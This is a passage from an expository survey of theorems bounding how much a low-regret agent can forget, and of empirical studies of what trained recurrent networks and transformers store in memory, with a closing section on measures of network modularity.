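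Nayebi shows that the mean squared error of this estimate is at most 2*r* + 1/(4*K*²) for an agent with average regret *r* over *K* lotteries. With ten lotteries and no regret, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05. A regret of 0.01 raises this bound to 0.15. With only one lottery, at λ = ½, the threshold bet becomes a yes-or-no bet, and the bound is 0.5 even for an agent with no regret.

The guaranteed prize in the corridor works like a lottery with λ = 0.7, so the colour is worth remembering. For any two different probabilities, there is a threshold between them at which the best choices differ, so a full range of thresholds also provides the variety of games that Wentworth had to assume.

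But the pressure to remember is much weaker in this case. An agent that doesn't distinguish the 0.9 history from the 0.6 history can behave as if the probability were about 0.75 after both. It then makes mistakes only for lotteries between 0.6 and 0.9, and these mistakes lose little because the two options are close in value. Its average regret over evenly spaced thresholds is about 0.014, compared with 0.444 for an agent that forgets which way the light pointed. An agent could therefore have quite low regret without remembering how reliable its evidence was.

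### Hidden regimes and the comparison with emotion

Sometimes the hidden information is which rule currently applies. Suppose the light now appears at the junction. In some episodes it appears on the same side as the reward and in others on the opposite side, and a sound at the start of the episode indicates which. Two agents that heard different sounds can both see a light on the left at the junction but need to turn in opposite directions.

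Nayebi calls such background conditions regimes. The earlier bound has a corollary for cases where two histories with the same current observation call for opposite bets only if they come from different regimes. In these cases, the probability that a drawn pair and test call for opposite bets and the agent aliases the pair is at most 2*r*/*c*(γ). If the light follows the current rule 90% of the time, an agent with a regret of 0.05 can again confuse at most about 11% of such pairs.

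Nayebi takes this as a reason to expect capable agents to maintain persistent internal variables that track the regime. He compares these variables to the emotional and bodily states that influence an animal's behaviour, attention and learning across many tasks, and calls them functional primitives of emotion. He limits the comparison to how the system is organised and makes no claim about feelings or any particular theory of emotion.

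Even with that restriction, the corollary supports only part of the comparison. It requires the agent to distinguish the regimes when a decision depends on them. A record that the agent uses for only one type of decision would satisfy it. Emotion is an interesting comparison because it acts as a single variable with a broad influence on attention and learning, but the proof does not require such a variable.

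### Hidden domains

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, reach a similar conclusion for ordinary actions and rewards rather than bets. In their setting, each episode takes place in a domain that determines how the world responds to the agent's actions. The domain stays the same throughout the episode and is the only thing the agent cannot see. The "up" control might move the agent up in one domain and down in another.

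Suppose that any good policy passes through the same state in two domains, and that each domain has its own set of good actions there. The two sets don't overlap, and in each domain every good action is worth at least *g* more than every other action. Suppose also that a single agent comes within ε of the best achievable value for every goal in every domain.

Let ρ be the minimum probability of reaching the shared state, at step *t*, and let *d* be the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. If the agent picks an action outside the good set with probability *x*, it loses at least ρ*dᵗgx*. Its total loss is at most ε, so *x* can be at most

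η = ε / (ρ*dᵗg*)

The agent therefore takes one of the first domain's good actions with probability at least 1 − η in the first domain and at most η in the second, where those actions are bad. The current state and the goal are the same in both domains, so the difference has to come from memory. Yamin and colleagues measure the difference in memory by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the agent reaches the state at the same step in both domains, the distance between its two distributions of memory states must be at least 1 − 2η.

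For example, suppose the agent always reaches the shared state, with a discount factor of 0.9, a value gap of 1 and a permitted error of 0.05. At step 10, *dᵗ* is 0.349 and η is 0.143, so the memory distributions must differ by at least 0.71. An observer who saw only the agent's memory could then tell two equally likely domains apart at least 86% of the time. The required difference shrinks as the shared state comes later, and reaches zero at step 22. By step 40, a value gap of 1 is worth only 0.015 at the start of the episode, so the agent could choose wrongly every time and stay well within its permitted error. This limit comes more from the objective than from the proof, since an agent that discounts the future this steeply gains little from remembering something for 40 steps.

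The corridor also meets the theorem's bound exactly if we treat the side of the reward as the domain and let the light come on just after the start. In the "left" domain, the best policy always turns left and never fails. An agent that follows the light succeeds nine times out of ten, so η is 0.1. (The length of the corridor doesn't matter, because discounting reduces the agent's shortfall and the value gap by the same factor.) The memory distributions must therefore differ by at least 0.8. An agent that stores the cue has "left" in memory in 90% of left-domain episodes and 10% of right-domain episodes, a difference of 0.8.

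This example also shows how demanding the premise is. Yamin and colleagues compare the agent with the best policy for each domain, which in effect already knows the domain. If the light is right only 51% of the time, even the best possible agent falls short of this standard by 0.49, and the guaranteed difference is just 0.02. Nayebi measures regret against the best bet given the same history, so an agent that makes the best use of poor evidence has no regret.

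Yamin and colleagues tested their two theorems in a small gridworld. They say the first shows that memory must separate the domains "but not how". The second describes more of the memory's content. It assumes that one can use the agent's memory to estimate the value of each action for a set of simple goals that probe what happens one step ahead. Two histories with the same memory state must then lead to similar predictions, and a decoder could recover the local transition probabilities from memory. If the value estimates are accurate to 0.03 and the probes match the relevant predictions to within 0.02, the decoder's error is at most 0.10. Success at the original goals does not guarantee that memory contains what the second theorem assumes, so the theorem gives no separate reason to expect such a rich memory.

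### How much the premises leave out

Few real tasks require an agent to announce a bet and then carry out the actions for it. Nayebi defends this setup by arguing that any agent could commit internally to one of two plans before acting, so requiring an announcement loses no generality. This is convincing when there are only two options, because a more general form of the regret formula applies to any such choice. If the better option succeeds with probability *u*₁ and the worse one with probability *u*₂, an agent that chooses the worse one with probability *w* has a regret of *w*(*u*₁ − *u*₂)/*u*₁. Suppose that after one history the first plan works 80% of the time and the second 50%, and that after another history these rates are swapped. An agent that can't distinguish the two histories has an average regret of at least ½ × 0.3/0.8, or about 0.19, whatever the plans involve.

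However, hidden information creates strong pressure for memory only where no single action is nearly good enough in all the situations that the agent might confuse. Many real choices include such an action as a compromise. Suppose the corridor's junction always has a third exit, with a guaranteed prize worth 85% of the reward. A memoryless agent can take that exit every time, with a regret of 1 − 0.85/0.9, or about 0.06. Yes-or-no bets exclude this compromise by design, but Yamin and colleagues' theorem allows for it through the value gap. The correct turn is worth 0.15 more than the prize, and an agent that always takes the prize falls short by the same 0.15, so η equals 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing.

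The evaluation must also include frequent tests that depend on the hidden information. If only 1% of an agent's bets concerned the side of the reward, forgetting the cue would add less than half a percentage point to its average regret. Nayebi acknowledges that no theorem can show that an agent must draw distinctions its goals never test. His paper's title refers to what capable agents must know, but the theorems are about agents that are capable at a specified family of tests. Extending them to a general-purpose agent requires an empirical claim that its tasks regularly depend on what it saw earlier.

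Nayebi also averages over a fixed distribution of histories, whereas a real agent's behaviour affects which histories it encounters. The agent that follows the wall on the cued side of a wide corridor scores 90% with a memoryless policy. It would do badly on pairs of histories that ended at the same wall, but it would meet such pairs only if an experimenter set them up. Low regret on the agent's own episodes therefore does not establish that it has memory. Yamin and colleagues deal with part of this problem by assuming that every near-optimal policy reaches the shared state. Whether that holds depends on the environment and has to be checked, and it is false in the wide corridor.

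The direction of the result is unsurprising, because an agent that treats two situations alike when they need different responses will get at least one of them wrong. The proofs by Wentworth, Nayebi and Yamin and colleagues all depend on this observation. The bounds add a measure of how much forgetting is compatible with how much success, including for agents that make mistakes or act at random. At a regret of 0.05, an agent can alias at most 11% of the relevant pairs if the light is right 90% of the time, and at most 30% if it is right 60% of the time. If the light is right only 51% of the time, the bound allows the agent to alias all of them. Someone who has measured an agent's regret can use such figures to decide whether its performance is any evidence of memory, which can't be decided from the qualitative argument alone.

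The bounds do not determine the form that memory takes. In each theorem, memory is an arbitrary function of the history that must have different values, or different distributions of values, in certain cases. Nayebi describes the result as showing the need for "belief-like memory", but an agent that stores only the side of the light has nothing resembling a probability in memory. Threshold bets come closer to showing that need, because they force the agent's choices to vary with the probability. Even so, the agent could store the whole history and calculate the probability only when it has to choose. Wentworth's assumption of minimal storage restricts the content of memory to the belief state but does not specify how it is encoded.

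The theorems also assume low regret. Nayebi predicts that belief-like states and other common features will appear across different architectures as AI systems become more capable. This prediction follows only for systems that achieve low regret on the right kind of tests, and training may fail to produce such systems, as it often did in Li and colleagues' memory chain.

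## What memories trained systems form

The aliasing bounds let us infer from an agent's score that it remembers something. Researchers have to read a trained network's internal activity, or interfere with it, to find out what the network remembers and whether training produced that memory.

### A fork with reversed controls

Yamin and colleagues built a gridworld called ForkWorld to test their theorems. A corridor leads to a fork with an upper and a lower arm, and each arm ends at a different goal. The agent sees its position and which goal it should reach. In half the conditions, the "up" and "down" controls are swapped, and the agent can discover this only by trying one and seeing which way it moves.

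The experiment trained six kinds of agent, eight times each, with a reward for reaching the right goal and a small penalty per step. The objective did not directly reward keeping a record of the controls. Memoryless agents succeeded in 19% of test episodes, recurrent agents in 75% or 78% (depending on whether they also received their previous action), and agents with a window of three past steps in 88%. Comparison with the memoryless agents exaggerates the value of memory, because an agent that committed to one arm would succeed half the time. A recurrent agent that received the state of the controls as an input reached only 78%, so the recurrent agents' shortfall probably came from training rather than missing information.

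Yamin and colleagues tested what the agents remembered with a probe, a small decoder trained to predict some quantity from a network's internal activity. Theirs used the activity at the fork to predict whether the controls were swapped. Its accuracy was 48% on the first arrival, as expected, since nothing in the corridor reveals the answer. On later visits, it was 97% to 100% for the agents with memory and 50% for the memoryless ones. A second decoder predicted the result of each action at the fork. Its error was 17% when it used the activity of the recurrent agent that saw only positions, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common result.

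These numbers fit the theorem's conclusion, but ForkWorld doesn't meet the theorem's premise. The theorem covers agents that perform nearly as well as the best policy for each setting of the controls, and that policy goes the right way immediately. An agent can't know the setting when it first arrives, so in at least one setting its loss is at least half that of a wrong move, which is just too much for the theorem to apply.

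Another possible, less interesting explanation of the probe result is that the probe identified the controls from the goal, which the agent can see. An efficient agent returns to the fork only after a wrong move. If it always tries "up" first, it returns with the upper goal only when the controls are swapped, and with the lower goal only when they are normal. The main comparison was with memoryless networks, but an untrained recurrent network given the same episodes would have been a more informative baseline.

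### What a probe can establish

A successful probe shows that the decoder can extract the information from the network's activity. The network may have had that information before training, or its policy might not use it.

An untrained recurrent network mixes every input into its state through random connections. The cue light in the corridor shifts the state in one direction or another, and traces of that shift can last for many steps. A probe trained on enough episodes may recover the cue from these traces. Researchers call this the reservoir effect.

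Beliefs can be easy to decode for a similar reason. In the corridor with several lights, each light shifts the logarithm of the odds by a fixed amount, so a running sum is enough to represent the belief. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*. When the hidden state changes deterministically, a suitable linear filter reproduces the logarithms from which one can compute the belief exactly. They constructed their filter for the purpose, so the proof doesn't imply that a random network contains one.

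A probe may also detect information that requires no memory. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) describes a recurrent agent that steers a simulated aircraft around others. Probes of the agent's recurrent state scored 0.80 to 0.86 for the aircraft's current position and 0.91 for its next action. The next action scored highest because the policy computes it from that same state. Evidence of memory has to come from quantities that the current observation no longer shows, and the study reports such evidence too.

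Controls deal with some of these problems. Running the same probe on an untrained network of the same design shows how much training contributed, and shuffling the labels shows how well the decoder could do by chance. Showing that the policy uses the information requires an intervention. In the corridor, an experimenter could swap the internal states of a left-cue agent and a right-cue agent halfway along. If each then turned the other way, the states carried the cue and the policy relied on it. A failed intervention is harder to interpret, because the edit may have missed a redundant copy of the cue or put the network in a state it never normally enters.

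### Memory compared with ideal beliefs

In some tasks we can calculate exactly what an ideal agent would remember. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks with long short-term memory on ten prediction tasks and four two-lever tasks, using reward alone in the lever tasks. In the simplest lever task, each lever pays out with a probability that stays fixed within an episode but changes between episodes. The agent has 20 pulls and must balance trying both levers against using the one that seems better. It needs to remember only four numbers, the counts of successes and failures for each lever.

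The trained networks behaved almost exactly like ideal agents. To compare their memories, Mikulik and colleagues trained one model to translate the network's state into the ideal agent's and another to translate in the opposite direction. They then measured how far each translated state was from the real one and how much worse an agent would do if it acted on the translated state. If both translations work, the two systems are equivalent in the sense that each can simulate the other.

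The network's state closely matched the ideal state in almost all tasks. But the match was often no closer than for untrained networks, which Mikulik and colleagues suspected was a reservoir effect. Before comparing the states, they also reduced the network's state to the directions in which it varied most, keeping as many directions as the ideal state has dimensions. This favours a match because it can discard extra information.

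Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, tracked how memory changed during training. Their networks learned to estimate the value of each action in tasks that included a T-maze and a simulated mountain hike. They estimated the mutual information between the network's state and the true belief rather than fitting a probe. Mutual information measures how much one reveals about the other, however that information is encoded. It rose during training for hidden variables that mattered to the task and fell for those that did not. Networks with higher mutual information also tended to earn more reward. A rise from the untrained starting point is better evidence of learning than a single measurement at the end, though it still doesn't show that the policy depends on the belief.

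More recent work has found that successful agents often remember more than they need. In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) applied the translation test to six classes of task. On the two-lever task, networks trained on reward alone came close to the ideal return, and a translator could recover the four counts from their memory, but translating the counts back into the networks' memory failed. A win followed by a loss on one lever gives the same counts as a loss followed by a win, so if the network's state differs after these two histories, no function of the counts can reproduce both states. The networks seem to have distinguished between histories that an ideal agent would treat as the same. A translator could also recover the counts from untrained recurrent layers, so an ordinary probe would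 have given a misleading impression of what the networks had learned.

Kuo and colleagues then trained other networks to predict the next observation and reward. They trained the memory only on these predictions, and used reward only to train the policy that read from it. The resulting memories were much closer to the ideal beliefs, even on tasks where both kinds of agent earned near-ideal returns. Reward therefore did not favor either the compact memory or the cluttered one. The compact memory was partly built in, since the training objective was to form a summary that predicts the future.

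Agents trained on reward alone and agents trained to predict differed on harder tasks. In one, an agent makes six choices among eleven levers. One of the first ten pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh pays at most 1, but the amount indicates which lever pays 5. The best plan is to pull the eleventh lever once and then keep pulling the lever it indicates. Agents trained on reward alone learned to pull the eleventh lever first but did not use the information consistently, whereas agents trained to predict learned the whole plan.

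The agents also differed when the task changed after training. In the tiger problem, an agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors and then opens a door. Kuo and colleagues trained agents on a version in which the tiger can move and each sound is right 70% of the time, then tested them with sounds that were right 80% of the time. Agents trained to predict scored −15.9 on average, while those trained on reward alone scored −25.6. Memory structure that training performance does not determine can affect performance under other conditions, although predictive training may have helped in ways unrelated to how compact the memory was.

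### Maps in navigating agents

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to reach target positions in simulated buildings. The agents could sense their own movement but could not see. They had a general recurrent memory and no mapping component, yet they reached about 95% of targets in buildings they had never visited, often by following walls. They used about 1,000 steps of past experience to do this.

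To find out what the memory contained, Wijmans and colleagues trained a second agent that started with the first agent's final memory and travelled between the same two points. It took shorter routes than agents that started with an empty memory or one from an untrained network. A separate decoder could reconstruct a rough floor plan from the memory. The plan tended to leave out detours the first agent had made while exploring, so the memory was not simply a recording of the journey.

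The comparison with an untrained baseline is good evidence that the spatial memory was learned. But the second agent is a kind of probe, because it was trained to read the first agent's memory. Its shortcuts show that the memory contained the geometry, but they don't show that the first agent used a map to choose its steps.

Later work has found learned spatial information in other settings. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) describes recurrent agents that forage in an open arena. Here too, the agents received no instruction to store a position, but linear decoders could recover their position relative to the origin of the arena's coordinates, and accuracy improved during training. Accuracy for distances relative to the agent stayed at chance level.

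*From Memories to Maps* (2025) tests more directly which memories a network uses. It describes a transformer that learned to navigate new mazes from experiences in its context. At the moment of choice, the experimenters blocked the network's access to all memories of a particular location and measured the effect on its decision. Only memories of locations within a limited distance of the agent's current position or the goal mattered. The study also found no sign that the network calculated values in the usual way or planned by working through a model of the maze. A network can contain a spatial layout without using it as a human would use a map.

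### Systems trained to predict

The clearest pictures of belief states come from networks that do not pursue goals. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the next symbol from a hidden process. One process, called Mess3, has three hidden states, so each belief about the current state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The beliefs that can occur after different sequences form a fractal. Shai and colleagues found this fractal in the network's activity when they fitted a linear map from that activity to the triangle.

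Like the probability of a test in a predictive state, the probability of the next symbol is an average weighted by the belief state. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), a study of transformers in games of chance, uses this relation to argue that a linear probe should recover the belief state if the network stores it. The relation doesn't show that the network stores it, because a network that kept only the next-symbol probabilities would predict the next symbol equally well.

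*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) points out that Mess3's beliefs and next-symbol probabilities are linear functions of each other. A linear probe therefore cannot show whether a network represents the beliefs or only the probabilities, and the fractal would appear in either case. Shai and colleagues had better evidence from another process, in which some beliefs give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. The network distinguished these beliefs, with the information spread over several layers.

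The 2026 study extended the test to pretrained language models, which read sequences from 40 hidden processes without further training. It fitted linear probes on 1,000 positions in a sequence and tested them on the other 4,000. The probes recovered beliefs better than controls that used shuffled beliefs, random beliefs or next-symbol predictions. This advantage was larger for the processes where theory predicted it would be, which is much stronger evidence than a high score alone.

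These results don't carry over directly to agents. A predictor is scored on every symbol, so nearly every distinction between beliefs affects its score, while an agent's score depends only on the distinctions that change its actions. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) examines an intermediate case, a transformer trained to predict recordings of goal-directed behaviour in a gridworld. Probes could identify the current subgoal even though the recordings didn't label it. But the probes did worse on networks trained beyond 100,000 steps, so more training does not always make a hidden quantity easier to decode.

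### Grid cells and the role of the designer

Mammals have neurons called grid cells, each of which fires when the animal is at any of many locations that form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. The pattern is so specific that its appearance in an artificial network looks like strong evidence of emergence.

In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent network on path integration, keeping track of position by adding up one's own movements. About a quarter of the units in one layer developed grid-like activity. An agent that used this network navigated well to goals. Silencing the grid-like units impaired its navigation more than silencing other units did, so the agent relied on them.

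However, the grid pattern depended a good deal on the designers' choices. They trained the network to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, which fire around a single location, and of simulated head-direction cells. The grid pattern came from this supervised objective, not from the reward for reaching goals. It also depended on dropout, a technique that randomly switches units off during training.

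Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks with different designs. Most learned path integration, but few developed grids. Grids appeared mainly when the simulated place cells' responses had a peak inside a ring of suppression and the width of this pattern fell in a suitable range. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the grids resulted from the researchers' choices rather than from path integration.

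Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or do not appear in trained path integrators* that an earlier theory by members of the group had already predicted which networks would form grids. According to that theory, the place-cell targets determine which spatial frequencies are most useful to the network. A target shaped like a peak with a surrounding ring favours waves of one length but no particular direction. If activity cannot be negative, the best combination is three such waves at 60° to one another, which add up to a hexagonal lattice. Grids should therefore appear reliably under these conditions and be absent under others, which Sorscher and colleagues said was what the large survey had found.

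The two sides disagree more about what causes the hexagons than about what networks do. The theory explains why certain targets produce hexagons, but a designer still has to choose those targets, and a network can track its position well without them. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) repeated this point in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* and also argued that the theory's predictions were only partly accurate.

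In *Self-Supervised Learning of Representations for Space Generates Multi-Modular Grid Cells*, from the same year, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues removed the place-cell targets altogether. They used an objective that rewarded general properties of a good code for position, such as giving different locations clearly different patterns of activity. The networks formed grids of several sizes, and the hexagonal lattice was emergent because nobody had specified it. But the objective rewarded a good spatial code directly, so the result does not show that an agent rewarded only for reaching goals would develop one.

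### Information that does not reach the action

A network may hold the right information and still act wrongly. *ALER* (2026) describes an agent with designed memory slots in a T-maze where special rules can change which turn a cue calls for. When three rules were combined, a probe of one internal layer identified the initial cue with 98% accuracy but the correct turn with only 70% (87% in successful episodes). For two markers that show which rules apply, accuracy at the same layer was only 70% and 64%. The agent therefore seems to have remembered the cue but had difficulty tracking the rules and combining them with it.

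*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a 20-billion-parameter language model that had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The prompt showed the whole grid at every step, so the task tested whether available information determines the action, without requiring memory of earlier moves. Before the model began to reason in text, probes could tell with 100% accuracy in new states whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Yet the model often chose poorly. In three failures examined in the paper, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction but moved that way anyway.

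The belief–action gap is the value lost by the chosen action compared with the best action under the decoded belief. It fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after, even though the accuracy of decoding the model's exact location also fell, from 35% to 13%. Reasoning apparently helped the model act on the information it had rather than represent the grid more accurately. The gap is a rough measure because it depends on values inferred from the model's own choices. Those values predicted only 29% of new actions before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four actions.

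Interventions gave a clearer result. When Okcu and colleagues inserted part of the reasoning from a different decision, the model's choice followed the inserted text. Editing the model's internal activity during reasoning had much less effect. In this model, the written reasoning was a record that controlled the action, while changing the representations that were easiest to decode did not reliably change the action.

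### Remembering what does not matter

The opposite failure is to depend on irrelevant history. In *POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) built pairs of simple video games that differ only in what the agent can see. In one game of each pair, the current image shows everything relevant, while in the other some of it is hidden. They trained agents with three kinds of recurrent memory, along with a memoryless network. The recurrent agents had a direct connection around the memory, so they could ignore the past.

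Wang and colleagues measured how sensitive an agent's value estimates at the end of an episode were to small changes in each earlier image. In the fully visible games, including balancing a pole on a cart, the estimates were sensitive to images from throughout the episode, even though only the latest image should matter. The agents still succeeded, with one type of recurrent network scoring between 0.97 and 0.99 out of 1 in the fully visible pole game.

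This is compatible with the bounds on aliasing, which don't limit what a good agent retains. It also qualifies the finding by Lambrechts and colleagues that information about irrelevant variables falls during training, because the information that remains can still affect the agent's estimates.

This memory became a problem when something unusual happened. Wang and colleagues recorded an episode of the pole game, added random noise to one image, and recalculated the agent's choices with everything else unchanged. The corrupted image could still change the chosen action 50 steps later. At 100 steps, it changed the estimated value but not the action. They describe this as a proof of concept on a toy problem, but the test changed the history directly and shows that the agent was using a record it didn't need.

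### When training does not reach the memory

A network may do poorly on a memory task even if it can remember. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL*, point out that making a task longer or more random can make it harder to learn even when the agent knows the belief state. A more informative test changes only the training signal and keeps the task and network the same.

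*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) did this with five recurrent designs and a memoryless network. In the cue task, an object near the start indicates the correct turn at a distant junction, but the agent has a narrow view and must go and look at it. In the path task, the agent must find an invisible path by trial and error, and each wrong step sends it back to the start. In the sequence task, the agent sees ten symbols and must repeat them in reverse. Some agents also received a bonus for reaching observations that were new within the episode. This bonus did not directly reward remembering. The table gives success rates over ten training runs when the task itself rewarded only final success.

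| Network | Cue | Cue, with bonus | Path | Path, with bonus | Sequence | Sequence, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| LSTM | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| RetNet | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Memoryless | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

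In the cue task, three recurrent networks stayed at chance without the bonus and exceeded 90% with it. They clearly had enough capacity to store one bit, but without the bonus they did not start learning to use it. Looking at the object brings no reward unless the agent remembers it, and the agent cannot learn to remember an object that it rarely sees. The bonus solved this problem by rewarding the agent for looking around.

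The path task needs far more memory, and the bonus helped some designs much more than others on that task. The memoryless agent did worse with the bonus, since seeing more of the grid doesn't help an agent that retains nothing. The bonus made almost no difference in the sequence task, because the symbols appear whatever the agent does and there was nothing to explore. The ranking of the designs also changed between tasks. RetNet did well on the path task with the bonus but never learned the sequence, while the GRU learned the sequence but did poorly on the path task even with the bonus.

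Malegaonkar and colleagues then changed the reward in the path task. Rewarding each correct step forward raised RetNet from 0.16 to 0.75 without any bonus. An equally frequent reward for stepping back onto familiar squares left every recurrent network at 0.07 or below. A small penalty for each wrong step reduced every network to zero, even though it did not change the best policy. The agents learned to stay on known safe squares, so they never found the path. Adding the bonus raised RetNet from zero to 0.55. The frequency of reward mattered less than whether it encouraged the behaviour that memory depends on.

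The study measured success and not the contents of memory, but the aliasing bound lets us infer something about those contents from success rates. The cue in the cue task is always right, so the margin is 0.5 and *c* is 1. An LSTM agent that succeeds 98% of the time has a regret of 0.02 and can confuse at most 4% of pairs of opposite cues, provided its position doesn't encode the cue. An LSTM agent that succeeds 50% of the time could confuse every pair without violating the bound. It may have failed to see the object, forgotten it, or stored it without using it, and only a probe or an intervention could distinguish these cases.

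## What counts as a module

The bounds on aliasing treat an agent's memory as a single object and leave open whether that memory, or the rest of the network, divides into modules. *The Generalist Brain Module* (2025), a review of networks that repeat the same component, notes that AI research has no settled definition of a module. Some researchers require a module to specialise in one kind of problem and not share its information, while others use the term for regular, repeated structure.

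A structural module is a group of units that are densely connected to each other and weakly connected to the rest of the network. A functional module is a group of units or weights that does one job, so removing it impairs that job but not others. A network can have either kind without the other. Two jobs may also be separated within a network in a way that can't be found by dividing its units into groups.

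### Two cues in one memory

Suppose the corridor has two junctions. At the start, the agent sees a light and hears a sound. The light always indicates the correct turn at the first junction, and the sound always indicates the correct turn at the second. The four combinations of turns are equally common. Let *x* be +1 if the light indicates left and −1 if it indicates right, and define *y* the same way for the sound.

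One network stores *x* in one unit and *y* in another. If an experimenter sets the first unit to zero, the agent's success at the first junction falls from 100% to 50%, while its success at the second stays at 100%. Setting only the second unit to zero lowers success at the second junction to 50% and leaves the first at 100%. Each unit counts as a functional module because of this pattern, which neuroscientists call a double dissociation.

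Another network stores (*x* + *y*)/√2 in its first unit and (*x* − *y*)/√2 in its second. It performs just as well, because the sum of the two activities divided by √2 is *x*, and their difference divided by √2 is *y*. If the experimenter removes the first unit, only the difference between the cues remains. That difference identifies both cues when they differ but is zero when they match, so the agent has to guess in half of the episodes and its success at each junction falls to 75%. Removing the second unit has the same effect, so neither unit is a functional module.

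The two jobs are still separable. The network's activity can be plotted as a point in a plane with one axis for each unit. The light moves this point along one diagonal, and the sound moves it along the other. If the experimenter removes only the activity along the light's diagonal, the agent guesses at the first junction but always succeeds at the second. The cues share every unit but occupy separate subspaces (sets of directions in the space of activity).

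A network could also use a single unit with the value 2*x* + *y*, which is −3, −1, 1 or 3. Setting that unit to zero ruins both jobs, and a single unit has no separate directions for them. Yet this network has what Nayebi calls informational modularity. When an agent's tasks fall into separate blocks, its memory is modular in this sense if it keeps the distinctions that each block requires. All three networks meet this condition because they distinguish the four combinations of cues. The condition concerns only what memory contains, so a memory can meet it without having any parts.

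The difference between units and subspaces matters in trained networks too. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, studied recurrent networks that had learned 11 cognitive tasks. They compared responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus with judging which of two stimuli was stronger. They searched for a change of coordinates that put what each task needed into its own block, then set each block to zero at every time step and measured the damage. In one type of network, assigning whole units to tasks gave a dissociation score of 0.00. Allowing the coordinates to rotate raised the score to 0.37, and a more general linear map raised it to 0.47.

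That extra freedom makes separation easier to find. If a network reads two answers linearly from its activity, along directions that are not parallel, some linear map always puts the two readings in separate coordinates, so zeroing one leaves the other unchanged. Saha and colleagues' test is harder to pass because they limit how much the map can distort the space, and because repeated damage can spread through the network's nonlinear dynamics. For pretrained vision and language models, they instead tested whether each subspace retrieved images or sentences that shared the right property. Successful retrieval shows that the information is separable, but it is weaker evidence that the network's functions are separable.

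### Counting connections

Measures of structural modularity treat a network as a graph, with units as nodes and weights as links. The most common score, *Q*, comes from Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*. It compares the share of links that fall inside groups with the share that random wiring would put there if every node kept its number of links:

*Q* = Σ_c [*L*_c/*m* − (*d*_c/2*m*)²]

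Here *m* is the number of links in the graph, *L*_c is the number inside group *c*, and *d*_c is the group's total degree, the sum of its nodes' link counts.

Suppose a network has two groups of four nodes, with every node linked to the others in its group and one link joining the groups. It has 13 links, six of them inside each group, and each group has a total degree of 13. So *Q* = 2 × [6/13 − (13/26)²], or about 0.42. If all eight nodes are linked to one another, there are 28 links, and the same split puts 12 of them inside groups. *Q* is then 2 × [6/28 − (28/56)²], or about −0.07, which means slightly fewer links fall inside groups than expected by chance.

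A score of 0.42 is high for two groups. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, note that the maximum for *g* groups of equal size is 1 − 1/*g*, which is 0.5 for two groups but 0.9 for ten. Scores for different numbers of groups are therefore hard to compare.

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) used the normalised cut instead. This measure divides the total weight of the links leaving each group by the group's total degree, then adds the results. Lower values mean better separation. The two loosely joined groups score 2 × 1/13, or about 0.15, and the fully linked graph scores 2 × 16/28, or about 1.14. When two groups have equal total degrees, *Q* is exactly half of one minus the normalised cut, so each measure can be calculated from the other.

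Normalised cut and *Q* disagree when the groups are uneven in size. Filan and colleagues divided each network into 12 groups and occasionally got a normalised cut near zero because a few tiny groups had become almost disconnected. The rest of the network was no more modular than before, so they retrained those networks. *Q* would have been close to zero for the same division, correctly indicating little modularity, because nearly all the links would also fall within the one large group by chance.

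But the division with the highest *Q* can merge small modules that are clearly distinct, as Fortunato and Barthélemy showed in *Resolution limit in community detection*. In a ring of 16 of the four-node groups, with a single link between neighbours, treating each group as a module gives a *Q* of 0.795, while merging them into eight pairs gives 0.804. This happens because random wiring in a larger graph would put so few links between any two groups that a single link counts as a strong tie.

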